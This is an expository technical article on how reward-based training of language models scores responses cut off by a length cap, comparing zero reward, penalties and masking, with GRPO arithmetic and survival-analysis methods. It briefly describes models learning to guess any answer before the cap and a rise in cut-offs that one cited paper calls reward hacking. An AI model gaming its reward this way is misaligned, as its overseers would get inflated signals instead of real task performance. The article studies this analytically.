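# Cut-off model responses in reward-based training: penalties, masking and the statistics of censored data

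## How a length cap hides the reward

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model answers the same question several times, and a program or another model scores each answer. The training software then changes the model so that it gives answers like the higher-scoring ones more often. The method suits mathematics and programming particularly well because a program can check the results.

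Reward-based training sets a maximum length for every response. A model that reasons at length will sometimes reach that limit and be cut off before it has given an answer to score. Trainers can give the cut-off response zero, give it less than a wrong answer would get, or leave it out, and their choice determines whether the model drifts towards brevity, rambling or early guesses. Medical statisticians have long worked on a similar problem with what they call censored data, which they get when a study ends before every patient's outcome is known.

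### From tokens to a training signal

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One token in the vocabulary, the end-of-sequence token, marks the end of the response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop as running until the model produces that token or the text reaches a maximum length. The length of a particular response therefore depends on the same random draws as its words and isn't fixed beforehand.

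The length cap is the maximum number of tokens a response may have in training before the software stops generation. A finished response is one that the model ends itself within the cap, and a cut-off response is one that the cap stops. The usual terms in papers for cut-off responses are "truncated" and "overlong", but "truncated" has a different meaning in statistics.

A response usually gets one reward, after its last token. For a mathematics problem, a checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system whose dataset and reward code later papers reuse, gives 1 if the two are equivalent and −1 otherwise. Many other projects use 1 and 0. The checker does not score the reasoning that leads to the answer.

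To turn rewards into changes in the model, trainers need a baseline, some notion of what an ordinary response to this prompt would have scored. Older methods train a second model, called a critic or value model, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and takes the baseline from their scores. For a group of G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is

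$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation; some variants leave the division out. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Say a group has eight responses scored 1 or 0, and three are right. The mean is 0.375, so each right answer sits 0.625 above it and each wrong one 0.375 below, and after dividing by the standard deviation of 0.48 the advantages are about +1.29 and −0.77.

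So a score matters only in comparison with the other scores in its group. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is also why trainers sample so many responses per prompt (DAPO uses 16). If a group contains only two different scores, the division cancels out the size of the gap between them, so a gap of a twentieth of a point changes the model as much as a gap of a whole point.

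### Why there is a cap at all

Long responses use a disproportionate share of computing resources. Each response in progress takes up memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, and it takes up more with every token. When memory runs short, the software has to pause or delay some responses. According to *Seer* (2025), this holds up the longest ones even further.

Waiting is a bigger problem, because in the common synchronous arrangement the software updates the model only after every response in the batch has ended, so one long response can leave all the other machines idle. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 99% of responses in mathematics training stayed within about 20,000 tokens, while the longest ran to 28,000. Across their workloads, GPUs sat idle for up to 30% of the total run time. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a more extreme setting, in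 which the software generates 256 responses at once and the last eight or fewer, each past 40,000 tokens, take 30–80% of the generation time. Generation takes 60–80% of training time in that setting. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) puts generation's share of training time at 64–82% and reports that it rises with the maximum response length.

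According to *DORA* (2026), extra compute cannot shorten the long tail of generation times, because a model produces tokens one at a time and the speed of each step depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read the model's weights from memory. A length cap can shorten the tail, but it cuts off the longest responses, which are often long because the problem is hard. *DORA* calls these responses indispensable for training because they carry rich learning signals.

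The share of responses that a cap cuts off varies widely. *DAPO*'s cap of 20,480 tokens would cut off almost none of the responses measured in *TIDE*. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions and evaluated them under a cap of 5,000 tokens. Responses grew longer throughout training, and by the end the cap was cutting off between 35% and 96% of them, depending on the run. In one finance run, the share rose from 9% to 96%.

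### One response at the cap

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, trained a small mathematics model with a cap of 3,072 tokens. They prompted the model to put its final answer in a box on the last line, and a checker gave 1 if the boxed answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose a response has set up the right equation and is working through the cases when it reaches token 3,072. The software stops it there, and the checker gives it 0 because it has no boxed answer.

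A wrong answer also gets 0, but only after the checker has compared it with the correct one, whereas a cut-off response gives the checker nothing to compare. With another 400 tokens, the model might have reached the right answer or a wrong one, or it might have kept repeating itself without ever finishing, and the unfinished text doesn't show which. The reward is missing, and the software records a 0 in its place. Early in the *PAEC* training, about a tenth of all responses were cut off. The share then fell quickly, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the model adapting to the length limit.

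Trainers usually handle the missing reward in one of three ways. The first is to give a cut-off response zero reward, the same as a finished wrong answer. This is the default, because a simple right-or-wrong checker marks both as wrong.

A cut-off penalty scores the response below a finished wrong answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives 1 for a correct boxed answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for no boxed answer, so a response that hits the cap before its answer gets the lowest score. *DAPO* has a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point by 20,480. The papers' own labels can be misleading. *DAPO* calls its default for cut-off responses punitive, but its basic rule gives −1 to any response without a matching answer. If the punishment is only that −1, it is zero reward in the sense used here.

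A format bonus can also easily penalize cut-off responses by accident. The *PAEC* runs give a bonus of 0.05 to any response that ends with a boxed answer, right or wrong, so a finished wrong answer scores 0.05 and a cut-off response scores 0. In a group of eight where seven responses end in wrong boxed answers and the cap stops the eighth, division by the standard deviation gives the cut-off response an advantage of about −2.6 and the wrong answers about +0.4 each, so training reinforces the wrong answers.

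Masking, the remaining option, leaves the cut-off response out of the training update. *DAPO* calls it overlong filtering, and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) defines it as setting the advantage to zero for every response that reaches the maximum length. *What Broke & Why* (2026) justifies masking on the grounds that an incomplete response offers nothing to learn from and that a model should not be penalized for being interrupted. If the trainer computes the group mean before zeroing the advantage, the cut-off response's score still shifts the advantages of the other responses, which removing the response before computing the mean would prevent.

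The discussion so far assumes that the reward depends on a final answer, which is not always true. A coding agent edits files as it works, and those edits remain even if the agent is cut off before it declares itself done. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains such an agent, can therefore score a run that hits a limit on tokens, turns or time. The run receives 0.5 if the task is solved anyway and zero if it is not. The cap hides much less in this case, although it still hides what the agent would have done next.

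### Censored lengths and missing rewards

Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, use a study of 825 women in Edinburgh diagnosed with ovarian cancer during the 1990s. By the time follow-up ended in December 2000, 550 had died. For the other 275, the researchers know only that each survived at least until the last contact. These women's survival times are right-censored, which means that only a lower bound is known. Patients can drop out of a study for many reasons, some connected with their health. When follow-up stops only because the study closes, statisticians call this administrative censoring. Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026), in *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, describe it as generally harmless for estimating survival times.

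A length cap censors response lengths in the same way. If the software stops a response at 3,072 tokens, we know only that its full length is above 3,072. *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length* (Nagpal, 2025) treats capped responses as censored data. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data, has standard tools for estimating the distribution of full lengths.

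But trainers mostly want to know the reward. A cut-off response gives a lower bound on its full length but no such bound on its reward, which could still be 0 or 1. In the cancer study, the reward corresponds to the cause of death. If a woman is alive at the end of follow-up, her time of death is partly known, but the cause is unknown. The comparison is imperfect because everyone dies eventually, while a model stuck in a loop may never finish. *DAPO* reports gibberish and repeated words in many excessively long responses, so some cut-off responses would probably never have reached a final answer.

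Administrative censoring is harmless in some settings, but not when it hides the reward. Although the cap is the same for every response to a prompt, it removes rewards only from the long ones, which may be right more or less often than short ones. Statisticians call this informative censoring, and it limits what their methods can recover.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the word "truncated" for different things. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* that, in statistics, a censored case stays in the dataset with its outcome partly known, whereas truncation removes the case altogether. In *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) give the example of a sample that includes only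 people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in it only if they died within 16 days. Such a sample makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it is, and without outside information, researchers cannot use it to work out what share of eventual deaths took longer than the sample could capture.

A response that machine-learning papers call truncated is censored in the statistical sense. Masking it makes the data truncated in that sense too, because the update then uses only responses that ended before the cap. Unlike an epidemiologist, who may not know how many cases are missing from truncated data, the trainer can count the dropped responses, although the usual masked update doesn't use that count.

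### Condition of use or saving in training

Whether any of this is a problem depends on why the cap is there. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit in simulated robotics and similar control tasks. A limit can be part of the task, so that the agent should do as well as possible within it, or it can just divide training into convenient pieces when the task has no natural end. In the paper's example of a simulated hopping robot, if the limit is part of the task, the best policy is to leap forward at the last moment and fall over, because nothing after the limit counts. If the robot is supposed to keep hopping, that leap defeats the purpose. When the algorithm treated the limit as a mere interruption, the robot trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million.

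If a language model will face the same length limit in use as in training, a response that exceeds the limit is a failure. Its reward is known, because the user would have received no answer. Zero is also the correct score when trainers set a tight limit to teach the model to reason more briefly. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes one such method, ThinkPrune, which gives zero to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit from round to round.

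The *PAEC* experiments are the other case, in which the cap only saves computation. The paper attributes its training cap of 3,072 tokens to limited computing resources, and the same models had 8,192 tokens in the final evaluation. A correct solution that needs 4,000 tokens would score 0 in training and full marks in the test. The 0 is a guess, because the solution was cut off before its final answer could be observed.

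Many projects fall in between, because even a generous deployment has some limit. Suppose deployment allows 32,000 tokens and training allows 8,000. A response that would have finished at 20,000 tokens has a missing reward, while one that would have needed 50,000 fails under either limit, but the two can look the same when training cuts them off at 8,000.

When a limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the value model's estimate of the remaining reward to the reward so far. GRPO has no value model to provide this estimate, because it omits one to save memory and compute.

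## What each scoring rule pushes the model to do

Under zero reward, a model can raise its training score by getting more answers right or by running into the cap less often. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write this as a product. For a given prompt, let p be the finish probability, the chance that a response ends within the cap, and let r be the finished accuracy, the share of finished responses that are correct. Only a response that finishes and is correct scores 1, so the mean score on the prompt is

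$$J = p\,r$$

and training accuracy is the average of this product over all prompts.

Suppose 60% of responses finish and half of those are right, which gives a score of 0.30. If training raises the share that finish to 80% but lowers accuracy among them to 45%, the score still rises to 0.36. He et al. saw roughly this pattern in the first hundred steps of one of their runs.

### Where the push to finish comes from

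Trainers change a model by following gradients. The gradient of a quantity, written with the symbol ∇, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the quantity fastest. By the product rule,

$$\nabla J = p\,\nabla r + r\,\nabla p$$

The term p∇r makes finished responses more accurate, and r∇p makes responses finish more often. Because the weight on ∇p is r, the push to finish is strongest on prompts the model already answers well and disappears on prompts where no finished response is correct. Yang and colleagues call the overall effect an "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses.

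With a cut-off penalty, a cut-off response scores −c and a finished wrong answer still scores 0. The mean score becomes pr − c(1 − p), and its gradient is

$$p\,\nabla r + (r + c)\,\nabla p$$

Now the push to finish no longer depends on being right. On a hopeless prompt, with r at zero, it still has weight c.

Masking takes one more step to analyse, because the update no longer follows from a mean score. For each sampled response y, GRPO takes the parameter change that makes y more likely, ∇log π(y), and multiplies it by the advantage. The average of ∇log π(y) over all responses is zero, since the probabilities always sum to one and one response can gain only at the expense of others. This is why trainers can subtract the same baseline b from every score without changing the average update. The average over finished responses alone, with cut-off ones counting as zero, is ∇p. A trainer who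 masks subtracts b only from the finished responses, so the baseline no longer drops out:

$$\nabla(pr) - b\,\nabla p = p\,\nabla r + (r - b)\,\nabla p$$

He and colleagues distinguish two ways to mask, which differ only in b. If the cut-off responses stay in the group mean with a score of 0, then b = pr and the weight on ∇p is r(1 − p). If the trainer removes them before taking the mean, then b = r and the weight is zero.

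These formulas leave out the division by the standard deviation. That division multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it mostly changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which studied models trained on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, found that the division led to longer responses and lower final performance. The formulas also treat the baseline as exact. In a real group, the mean includes each response's own score, which shrinks the average update without changing its direction.

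### A guess about answers nobody saw

If the cap exists only to save compute, the trainer would like to raise the accuracy that the model would have without it. Let u be the would-be accuracy, the share of cut-off responses that would have been correct had they gone on. The uncapped accuracy is pr + (1 − p)u, and its gradient is

$$p\,\nabla r + (r - u)\,\nabla p + (1 - p)\,\nabla u$$

Every scoring rule shares the term p∇r with this ideal but lacks the term (1 − p)∇u, which would improve the long responses themselves. The rules differ only in their weight on ∇p. Setting a rule's weight equal to r − u and solving for u gives the would-be accuracy at which that weight would be right.

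| Rule | Weight on ∇p | Would-be accuracy that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off penalty of c | r + c | −c |
| Zero reward | r | 0 |
| Masking, cut-offs kept in the baseline | r(1 − p) | pr |
| Masking, cut-offs removed from the baseline | 0 | r |

Masking a cut-off response sets its advantage to zero, which in effect gives it a reward equal to the baseline. If the baseline is the mean reward of only the responses that finished, masking amounts to assuming that the cut-off responses would have been right exactly as often as the finished ones.

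That seems generous if the longest responses come from attempts that are going badly. If cut-off responses would sometimes have been right, but less often than finished ones, then u lies between 0 and r. Zero reward then pushes too hard towards finishing, while masking with removal doesn't push hard enough. Keeping the cut-offs in the baseline gives a weight in between, but there is no particular reason for pr to be the right value. It is close to r when nearly everything finishes and close to zero when almost nothing does, regardless of how the cut-off responses would have turned out.

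Accuracy is never negative, so a penalty cannot be an estimate of u. A penalty makes sense only if running out of room is worse than being wrong, which could be true when the cap also applies in actual use. Even then, if the user gets nothing from either a wrong answer or a missing one, the quantity to maximize is pr, so a cut-off response should get zero reward rather than a penalty. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, a cut-off response should score higher than a wrong one.

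### One group of eight

Suppose a prompt has eight responses, of which three are correct, two are wrong and the cap cuts off three, so p is 5/8 and r is 3/5. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are as follows.

| Rule | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Each cut-off response | Weight on ∇p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off penalty of 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Zero reward | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0.6 |
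| Masking, kept in the baseline | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Masking, removed from the baseline | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the group mean is zero and wrong answers have zero advantage, so training does nothing to discourage them. With removal, a wrong answer gets −0.6, much worse than under zero reward, while a cut-off response gets nothing, so training discourages only wrong answers. If the two wrong responses had continued until they hit the cap, the finished accuracy would have been 3/3 instead of 3/5 with no more correct answers.

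The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, offers an independent way to check the weights. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that it also describes training. An update changes the average level of any response trait by the covariance between that trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. The researchers trained a small model with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints in the prompts, rewarding only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint, and the equation's estimates closely tracked the change.

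Finishing within the cap is a trait of a response, so the equation applies to it too. Suppose an update raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to how far its advantage lies from the average. The change in p is then proportional to p(1 − p) times the weight in the table. For the group of eight, that product is 0.375 with the penalty, 0.141 with zero reward, 0.053 with masking that keeps the cut-offs in the baseline, and 0 with removal.

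In practice, all responses share the same parameters, so the term p∇r can change the finish probability p even when ∇p has a weight of zero. If the changes that make finished answers more accurate also make responses longer, p falls, and removal does nothing to push it back up. He and colleagues saw the share of cut-off responses rise under removal and called this a form of reward hacking.

### Rewarding wrong answers for ending

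Suppose a harder prompt produces five wrong answers and three cut-off responses. Zero reward and both forms of masking give every response an advantage of zero. A penalty of 1 makes the group mean −0.375, so each wrong answer gets +0.375 and each cut-off response gets −0.625. Training then makes all five wrong answers more likely, only because they finished. A smaller penalty doesn't help if the trainer divides by the standard deviation, because the group has only two different scores and the division cancels the penalty's size.

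Even when some responses are correct, a wrong answer scores above the group mean whenever the number of correct responses is less than c times the number of cut-off ones. With a penalty of c = 1, this happens in a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four cut-offs. On hard prompts, this teaches the model to give any answer before it reaches the cap.

What counts as a penalty depends on the gaps between scores, and the signs are no guide. With the −1 that *DAPO* gives to wrong and cut-off responses alike, the mean in the first group of eight is −0.25 and the advantages are +1.25 for correct responses and −0.75 for all others, exactly twice those under zero reward. Division by the standard deviation removes the factor of two. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. With k correct responses out of N and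 only two scores in play,

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}} \;\text{ if correct}, \qquad A = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}} \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The rewards themselves do not appear in it.

Scoring schemes are easier to compare when they are shifted and rescaled so that a finished wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1. On this scale, the scores 1, −1 and −2 in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* give a penalty of c = 0.5, and the small bonus for a boxed answer in Yang and colleagues' experiments is equivalent to c = 0.05.

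*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has a larger hidden penalty. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.5 for following the required format, minus a deduction that reaches 0.3 at the cap. The format includes a closing tag at the end, which a cut-off response will almost never have. A wrong answer in the required format therefore scores 0.5 and a cut-off response scores −0.3, so the effective penalty for being cut off is 0.8.

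### Guess now or keep going

The choice that the model faces in the middle of a response can be reduced to three numbers. If it commits to an answer now, the answer is correct with probability q. If it keeps reasoning, it finishes within the cap with probability f, and an answer that finishes is then correct with probability a. Let v be the score that a cut-off response receives, openly or in effect. Guessing has the higher expected score when

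$$q > f a + (1 - f)\,v$$

The last column of the first table gives the values of v: −c for a penalty, 0 for zero reward, and pr or r for the two forms of masking. Over many samples, training reinforces whichever choice scores better on average, even though the model doesn't do this calculation.

Suppose q is 0.5, f is 0.5 and a is 0.8. Under zero reward, continuing is worth 0.4, so guessing is better. Under a penalty of 1, continuing is worth −0.1, which is worse than a guess with no chance of being right. Under either form of masking, continuing is better than guessing. Without a cap, continuing would be worth 0.4 + 0.5u, where u is the share of cut-off responses that would have come out right, so it would beat guessing only if u were above a fifth. Zero reward or masking may therefore favor the wrong choice here, depending on u, which nobody observes during training.

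Zero reward therefore favours guessing whenever q exceeds fa. With the cut-offs removed from the baseline, f does not affect which choice training favours. If these are the only two choices, the finished accuracy r is a weighted average of q and a, so the condition above reduces to q > a. Even if f is 0.05, so that the cap stops 19 of every 20 attempts to continue, training still favours continuing, because the few responses that finish are right 80% of the time.

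Keeping the cut-offs in the baseline limits this. If the model guesses half the time, its mean score is 0.27 and continuing is worth about 0.30, which is less than guessing is worth. But as guessing becomes more common, the baseline rises and continuing looks better again, so the model tends to end up mixing guessing and continuing.

### A penalty that starts before the cap

A penalty that applies only at the cap treats a response of 20,479 tokens and one of 20,480 quite differently. *DAPO* smooths the step with its gradual penalty, a second reward that depends only on the length |y| of the response:

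$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

L_max is the cap and L_cache is the margin of 4,096 tokens below it. A response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the margin, loses 0.5. A correct response that ends just before the cap loses almost a full point and scores about 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer. A cut-off response scores −2, which corresponds to a penalty of c = 0.5 after rescaling.

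Inside the margin, the formula also lowers the score of responses that finished. A correct answer at 18,432 tokens has a known reward of 1, but the trainer reduces it to 0.5. This reduction is a penalty on length, not a correction for a missing reward, and whether it is sensible depends on whether long responses have drawbacks in use. The benefit is that shorter responses inside the margin score better than longer ones, which pushes the model to shorten its responses before they reach the cap.

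The model still has an incentive to end with any answer at all. Suppose a group has one correct answer and three wrong ones, all short, and four cut-off responses. The mean is −1.25, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.25. *DAPO* avoids the worst case because it discards every prompt on which none or all of the responses are correct. The group with five wrong answers and three cut-offs would therefore be left out of the update.

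### How length dilutes a penalty

So far, the update has summed the gradients of all the tokens in each response. Standard GRPO instead averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so each token's share of the advantage is the advantage divided by the response's length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this gives longer wrong answers a smaller penalty per token.

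Suppose that in the first group of eight, correct responses are 2,000 tokens long, wrong ones are 3,000, and the cap is 8,000. A reward of zero gives wrong and cut-off responses the same advantage, −0.375. Per-response averaging spreads this over 3,000 tokens in a wrong response and 8,000 in a cut-off one, so each token in the wrong response gets about 2.7 times the penalty. If a model gets stuck repeating a phrase until the cap, the penalty on each repetition is very small.

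*DAPO* attributes an unhealthy growth in length to this averaging and averages over all tokens in the group instead. It reports that the change raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, only from 41 to 42 points, but made the growth in length steadier. The variant Dr. GRPO drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, this reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier.

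Per-token averaging creates its own imbalance, as *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages of correct and incorrect responses in a group sum to zero. But when every token counts equally, each side's weight is also proportional to its average response length. In the example, the correct responses average 2,000 tokens and the others 6,000, so the negative side of the update outweighs the positive side three to one. Cut-off responses contribute most of the negative side because they supply two thirds of the group's tokens.

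Huang and colleagues trained two models, with caps of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, on two sets of mathematics problems. The larger model reached higher peak accuracy with per-token averaging than with per-response averaging on both sets. The smaller model's final accuracy was lower with per-token averaging, at 43.6% against 44.8% on one set and 43.5% against 46.1% on the other. The gap in length between negative and positive responses was consistently larger in the smaller model's runs, which is consistent with their explanation. Their own method averages over tokens separately for positive and negative responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, mostly by small margins.

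The effect of a penalty on cut-off responses therefore depends on how the loss is averaged as well as on the penalty's size. The same −0.375 is weak on each token under per-response averaging but dominates the group's update under per-token averaging. So two projects that both report giving zero reward can push their models towards brevity with very different force.

### Do negative rewards make responses longer?

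Fatemi and colleagues argue that negative rewards in general lengthen responses. If so, penalizing cut-off responses could backfire.

They begin with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that trains a value model. Let T be the length of a response and R its final reward minus the value model's last prediction. A setting λ, usually 0.95, controls how far back from the end the reward reaches. Up to a constant and an error term, they show that the average loss per token is

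$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With R at −0.5, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01, and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of 0.001. The argument is that because training lowers the loss, it favours longer wrong answers.

But the formula only weakly supports the conclusion. The software samples the responses before it adjusts the probabilities of their tokens, so the lengths are already fixed and it cannot lower the loss by swapping a short response for a long one. The formula does show that long wrong responses get a weaker push than short ones, which is the dilution described above.

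Their main experiment has a similar problem. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems. It always got them wrong, so its reward was always −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. But under their formula, longer responses have a lower loss whatever made them longer, so the correlation cannot show that the loss caused the growth.

Their argument about GRPO is more direct. When a response ends with the end-of-sequence token and has a negative advantage, the update makes that token less likely at that point. The model is then more likely to continue, so responses get longer.

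*Cliff* (2026), which proposes training with a teacher model that marks the first mistake in a solution, gives a counter-argument. The negative advantage applies to every token of the response, so at each earlier point where the model could have stopped, the update makes continuing less likely and stopping more likely. *Cliff* adds up the advantages of all the tokens that continue a response and subtracts those of the tokens that end one. The result for a group is proportional to the average length of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. By this account, GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are already longer on average.

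That count gives a token in mid-sentence, where the chance of stopping was practically nil, as much weight as a token at a natural stopping point. A standard formula, which Fatemi and colleagues derive in their appendix, allows a fairer count. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. If h is the probability of ending at some point and the model draws another token there, the update moves the logit for ending by −Ah. If the model does end there, the logit moves by A(1 − h). Let H be the sum of h over all the points in a response. If the pushes at different points add up, the total is

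$$A(1 - H) \;\text{ for a finished response}, \qquad -A\,H \;\text{ for a cut-off one}$$

Suppose a response has three natural stopping points, each with a 50% chance of ending, and the answer is wrong, with A = −1. If the response ends at the first point, H is 0.5 and the total is −0.5, which is a push against ending, as Fatemi and colleagues claim. If it ends at the second, H is 1 and the total is 0, so there is no net push. If it ends at the third, H is 1.5 and the total is +0.5, which is a push towards ending. A negative reward therefore lengthens responses that stopped early and shortens those that stopped late.

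The evidence on finished responses fits this mixed picture better than a general rule. Fatemi and colleagues also trained on problems that the model could sometimes solve, with success rates between 16% and 37.5%, and responses became shorter as accuracy rose under both PPO and GRPO. The count in *Cliff* also predicts shortening, at least for a model like this, because before training its wrong answers on one mathematics test averaged 11,519 tokens and its correct ones 3,518. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on the four unsolvable olympiad problems, every advantage was zero, so the argument from negative rewards did not apply. Responses still shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, which they attribute to the term in the loss that holds the model close to its starting version.

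Other details of training can also reverse the trend in response length. Liu and colleagues trained the same vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that computes its correction for each whole response rather than for each token. With only the loss function changed, responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the data made them grow under GSPO as well. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, and repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO to remove the length bias. The trends in accuracy stayed the same, so the bias does not seem to explain them.

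There is much less room for dispute about cut-off responses. The theorem of Fatemi and colleagues covers only responses that end with the end-of-sequence token, which cut-off responses lack. In the example, a response that passes all three stopping points and reaches the cap has H = 1.5, so an advantage of −1 gives a total of +1.5, all of it towards ending. *Cliff* makes the same point in words and treats it as a safeguard. Because its teacher might find no mistake in a long unfinished solution and credit most of it, the method counts every cut-off response as wrong from the first token.

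Masking removes that push, so only the finished responses determine length. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, the more cut-off responses the trainers masked, the faster outputs grew towards the cap. Masking 30% of them produced about the same growth as masking them all.

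## What survival analysis can and cannot recover

The right scoring rule depends on u, the would-be accuracy of the cut-off responses, which an ordinary training run does not measure. Survival analysis is good at estimating how long responses would have been, at least up to the largest cap in use. To estimate the missing rewards as well, it needs some long responses that run to the end for reasons unrelated to their content, and a run with one fixed cap has none.

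### How long would the responses have been?

The survival function S(k) is the share of responses longer than k tokens. The hazard h_k is the chance that a response ends at token k, given that it has not ended before. A response longer than k tokens has passed up every earlier chance to end, so

$$S(k) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k)$$

Doctors have to estimate hazards from many patients, but a language model computes its own hazard of ending the response at every step, as the probability of the end-of-sequence token. The sum of these probabilities over a response, H, determines whether a negative reward lengthens or shortens responses.

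*Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui, 2026) uses these probabilities to predict length. Diffusion language models fill in a row of blank positions over several passes, so the row's length has to be set before they start. A single pass over a long blank row gives a probability of ending at each position. Kobyzev and colleagues treat these probabilities as hazards, compute an expected length and set the row to that length. This made generation roughly three to seven times faster on five benchmarks, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

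An ordinary model has no such shortcut, because its probability of ending at token 5,000 depends on the 4,999 tokens before it, and a response cut off at 3,000 doesn't have them. But the lengths of a whole batch can still be estimated with the Kaplan-Meier estimator. At each length where some response ended, it divides the number that ended, d, by the number still running just before, n, and uses the result as the hazard:

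$$\hat S(k) = \prod_{\text{endings at or before } k}\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)$$

A cut-off response counts towards n until it reaches its cap, then drops out without being counted as an ending. Suppose eight responses have different caps because each must fit in a fixed window along with its prompt, and the prompts differ in length.

| Tokens | What happens | Still running just before | Factor | Estimated share longer than this |
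|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one ends | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 150 | one cut off | 7 | – | 0.875 |
| 200 | one ends | 6 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 250 | one ends | 5 | 4/5 | 0.583 |
| 300 | two cut off | 4 | – | 0.583 |
| 400 | one ends | 2 | 1/2 | 0.292 |
| 500 | one cut off | 1 | – | 0.292 |

The survival analysis estimate is that 42% of responses end within 256 tokens. Two simpler methods give higher figures, which make responses look shorter than they are. Treating the cut-off responses as complete gives 50%, because four of the eight recorded lengths are below 256. Dropping the cut-off responses gives 75%, because three of the four finished responses are below 256.

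Nagpal tested the estimator on written conversations whose true lengths were known. The last assistant turn was the response and everything before it was the prompt, and the two shared a window of 512 tokens. If they didn't fit, Nagpal treated the response as cut off where the window ended. The table gives the share of responses under 256 tokens.

| Method | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
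| True share | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Kaplan-Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |
| Cut-offs counted as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Cut-offs dropped | 0.601 | 0.653 |

Kaplan-Meier comes closest on both splits, though it slightly overestimates the lengths. The estimator assumes that a response's cap is independent of its length, but here the cap depends on the prompt. If long conversations tend to end in short replies, the estimate would be too high. The paper's toy example contains an error. Its figure shows three finished responses out of eight, but according to the text, dropping the cut-off ones leaves four. The error doesn't affect the conversation results.

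All of this is about length. Nagpal's method has no place for whether a response was right.

### Right and wrong endings

The next step is to track how each response ended. Right and wrong answers are what statisticians call competing risks, because whichever happens first rules out the other. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies this to language models, with a separate hazard for each kind of ending.

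They illustrate it with three responses by one model to the same question, the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error, ruled out 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing whether 43 divides the number when it reached the 4,096-token cap.

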